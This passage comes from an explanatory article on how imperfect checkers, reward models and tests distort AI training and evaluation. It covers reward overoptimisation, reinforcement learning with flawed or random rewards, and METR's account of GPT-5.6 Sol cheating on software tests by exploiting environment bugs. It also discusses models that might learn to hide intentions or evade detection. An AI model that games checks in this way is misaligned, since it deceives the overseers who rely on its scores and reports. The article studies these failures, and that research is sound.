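| 3 | 672 | 211 | 117 | 461 |
| 10 | 714 | 280 | 6 | 434 |
| No limit | 716 | 284 | 0 | 432 |

Resampling can solve at most about 72% of these tasks, so a model that solves 80% on the first attempt still does better. In the last column, a wrong program subtracts as much as a correct one adds, and the score is highest when resampling stops after two attempts. Most of the easy tasks are finished by then, so later attempts go mainly to the hard tasks, where only 37% of accepted programs are correct.

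When Stroebl and colleagues set the harm of a wrong program at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for each of the four models they compared. If mistakes are harmful enough, it is best not to use the model at all. For some model families, wrong programs that passed the checker became more common only slowly as attempts increased, which made many more attempts worthwhile when mistakes did little harm. The team found no obvious reason for this difference between families.

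Weaker models would do worse even if the tests caught the same share of every model's mistakes, because they make more mistakes and so a larger share of their passing answers would be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weak models also write more fragile programs. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers accept a larger share of a strong model's mistakes, but fewer of its passing answers may still be wrong because it makes fewer mistakes.

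The study used models from 2024 or earlier and tests written by people. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, more than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong. Better tests would raise the limit on those tasks, but extra attempts cannot.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

A reward model scores answers, so a developer can generate many and keep the one with the highest score. That answer may be very good, or the reward model may have overrated it. Generating more answers makes it more likely that at least one is badly overrated. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

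Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been expensive, so they treated the scores from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true scores. This model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the team trained smaller reward models to predict its choices. They then selected answers, or trained a model to produce answers, that scored highly on a small reward model, and recorded the large reward model's scores for those answers.

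They tried two methods. In *best-of-n*, the generator writes *n* answers and the small reward model picks one. In *reinforcement learning*, training adjusts the generator's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Let *d* be the distance that either method has moved the output from the original generator's. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The true score *R*, which starts at zero, closely followed these curves:

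- Best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

The constants *α* and *β* depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, *α* describes the initial improvement and *β* the damage that accumulates as the answers become less like those the reward model learned from. (The second formula can't hold very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite.)

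The true score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-*n*, the peak is at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at *d* = *e*<sup>*α*/*β* − 1</sup>, and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance.

With illustrative values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, the true score under best-of-*n* peaks at 1.00 with about 150 answers, then falls to 0.95 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 60,000, while the small reward model's score keeps rising. The team chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

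One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, a small reward model picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, which it scored at 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge. The large reward model, which stands in for the truth, scored the tornado sentence at −0.34 and the sponge at 0.48. From 30,000 answers, the small model picked a description of a pothole. The large model evidently makes mistakes too, since it scored the pothole at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

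Larger reward models had a smaller *β*, so they withstood more optimisation. Training them on more comparisons also helped. A larger generator gained less but peaked at almost the same distance. Another remedy is to stop partway, collect fresh judgements and train a new reward model. Under Gao and colleagues' simplified assumptions, dividing the optimisation into *k* equal stages in this way would move the peak *k* times further out, though they expect the formula to fail if the stages become too short.

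*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The effect of the amount of preference data is less settled. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect.

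*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes several newer examples. In one, a model trained against a reward model that scored individual reasoning steps lost 43% of its gain in score when its answers were rephrased, so much of the gain had come from wording. In another, models trained against judges that reason before giving a verdict produced answers that also fooled the stronger judge used as ground truth.

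### Training on answers that passed a check

Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2022, was an early use of checking to produce training data. In its first stage, a model replied to requests meant to provoke harmful answers, criticised each reply against a principle from a written list, and rewrote it. Anthropic trained a model on the rewritten replies, which reduced the need for people to label harmful ones. Because the same model wrote and criticised the replies, any misconception it had learned would probably survive the rewriting.

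Developers can also have a model write many answers, discard those that fail a check, and train on the rest. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out when an imperfect checker is good enough to make such data useful. They considered questions with two possible answers. If the generator gives the wrong answer with probability *p*, the data is useful when

*p* < 1 / (1 + *f*/*t*).

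This is the same as requiring (1 − *p*)*t* > *pf*, which means that more correct answers than wrong ones pass the check. With unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on the passed answers then becomes as accurate as any classifier can be. If more wrong answers than correct ones pass, it learns the opposite of the truth. Similarly, in the vote among labels for a handwritten digit, a small majority is enough if there are enough votes.

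Without a check, *f* and *t* are both 1, so the generator has to be right more than half the time. With a true pass rate of 90% and a false pass rate of 20%, the generator can be wrong up to 82% of the time. The trained model can do better than the generator without contradicting the data-processing inequality, because the checker's verdicts add information.

The theorem covers simple classifiers and particular kinds of data, and its pass rates are averages over all questions. A language model might still learn a misconception about one subject if the checker passed mostly wrong answers on that subject and mostly right ones on others.

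Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues also trained a small model on a calculation from linear algebra. Its first-choice answer was within 1% of the correct result 20.2% of the time. When the model produced 50 candidates, at least one was that accurate 60.4% of the time, but the candidate it rated most probable was that accurate only 19.2% of the time. The model therefore needed a checker to pick out its accurate answers.

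In that task and in news summarisation, models trained on unchecked output were worse than the model that generated it, but models trained on output selected by an imperfect checker could be better than the generator. A stronger model was not always a better checker. Using Llama 2 to select from its own summaries worked better than using the newer Llama 3.

### Reinforcement learning from checkable answers

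Most openly available reasoning models now learn from a checker's verdicts while they train. The method is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, and according to Gupta and Joshi, the 2025 model DeepSeek-R1 made it popular. In a common version, each training step works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A program compares each final answer with an answer key, or runs the code against tests. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
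3. The training procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the model to make answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

If two of eight answers pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing answer gets about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every answer gets zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

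If the checker's mistakes are random, a correct answer earns an average reward of *t* and a wrong one an average of *f*, so *t* − *f* determines how strongly training favours correct answers. If *t* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.2, the signal is 70% as strong as with a perfect checker. Learning should be slower, but it should still favour correct answers as long as *t* is greater than *f*.

Some models tolerate a lot of random error. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%. It reached 75.9% when every reward was correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards on only 30% of the questions were reversed, so *t* − *f* doesn't predict the outcome by itself.

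Errors that the model can trigger are much more dangerous. Suppose a checker accepts any answer with some irrelevant feature, and one answer in 1,000 has it. This barely raises the false pass rate at first, but each time such an answer passes, training makes the feature more common. According to Gupta and Joshi, Egashira and colleagues built a checker with this kind of flaw for arithmetic problems. The model trained with it got 0.6% of the problems right, compared with 85.6% when the checker had no flaw. When a flawed checker accepted answers with the feature only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit the flaw.

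A reliable second checker helped only partly. Using it at every tenth training step kept learning from stalling, though learning was still delayed. Preventing collapse required using it at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the feature that the flawed checker rewarded.

The type of checker affects which mistakes to expect. On MATH-500, a program that compared final answers rejected 10.4% of the correct ones, often because of notation, and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a verifier rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. Its *t* − *f* was 0.50, compared with about 0.90 for the program. Accepting wrong answers is more worrying than rejecting correct ones, because a model may learn to produce more wrong answers.

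Some researchers train models without an answer key by treating the model's most common answer as correct. This can work for a while, but in one run the share of accurate rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. Outside checking can prevent much of the damage. In another study, the most common answer counted only if it came with a proof that Lean accepted. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine tests, almost the same as the 35.56 it averaged when trained on the true answers.

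Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen models, so this research depends heavily on one model family. Results from random rewards show why this dependence matters.

### Better scores from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with five rewards. One was assigned at random, as if by a coin flip for each answer. The table gives the gain on MATH-500 in percentage points.

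| What earned the reward | Gain |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| An answer in the requested format, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Coin flips contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had whatever ability produced the gain. Other model families seldom benefited, and Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse when trained with the coin-flip and wrong-answer rewards.

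One explanation is that training reinforced a useful behavior, writing computer code as part of the working. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with any of the uninformative or wrong rewards, the share with code rose to around 90% or higher.

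The change in habit probably explains only part of the gain. If each kind of answer had stayed as accurate as before, raising the share with code from 65% to 90% would have added only about 8 points. Even raising it to 100% would have added less than 12.

This explanation is incomplete without a reason why random rewards would strengthen a habit, since they should push the model towards and away from any behaviour equally often. In a February 2026 revision, Shao, Li and colleagues attribute the effect to *clipping*, a rule that limits how far one update can change the model's probabilities. They show that clipping can upset the balance between these pushes and amplify behaviour that was already common. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this. According to Gupta and Joshi, it finds the clipping effect too small to matter and reports gains in models outside the Qwen family, which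 it attributes to the strength of the original model.

Another explanation is that the model had seen the test problems in training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) checked this by giving models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the text of 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On new problems that the models could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that false rewards activate memorised answers, and traces the effect to particular layers of the network.

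Shao, Li and colleagues' results give this objection some support. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 competition, whose questions were newer than the models' training data, rewards that didn't use correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage. The AIME results are noisy, and memorisation and clipping could both have contributed. If the model had already memorised some answers, training that amplifies existing behaviour could have made it recall them more often.

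Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a different objection in an online post. They argue that several studies of this kind, including *Spurious Rewards*, measured the original models badly. A better prompt can raise a model's score without any training, so a gain over a poor starting score may overstate what training achieved. Shao, Li and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to its prompt, and that even an irrelevant prompt can raise its score before training.

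Researchers have not settled how much each explanation contributes. A higher score after training doesn't prove that the model learned from the checker's verdicts. Researchers can test whether it did by repeating the training with random rewards, using more than one model family, and including questions written after the models' training data was collected.

### How cheating changed the score of GPT-5.6 Sol

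In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the length of programming tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. Its usual measure, the *50% time horizon*, is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. But the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies to score better without solving the task as intended. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same software.

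| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest and equals nearly seven weeks of full-time work, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. Leaving out the cheating attempts doesn't solve the problem, because it removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

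METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on other test results and the general trend, it believes the model's abilities are not far beyond those of its rivals. The usual rule of counting attempts at cheating as failures also depends on a checker, because METR has to detect an attempt before it can count it. Any cheating it missed would make even the lowest figure too high.

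The evaluation doesn't show why the model cheated. Training with exploitable rewards is one possible cause, but METR notes that prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misconduct was open enough for OpenAI to notice and report. It also approved of the company's decision not to train the model against its written reasoning, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. If later models show less misconduct, they may be better behaved or may have learned to evade detection. METR says an ordinary test before release can't determine which is true, because finding out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.
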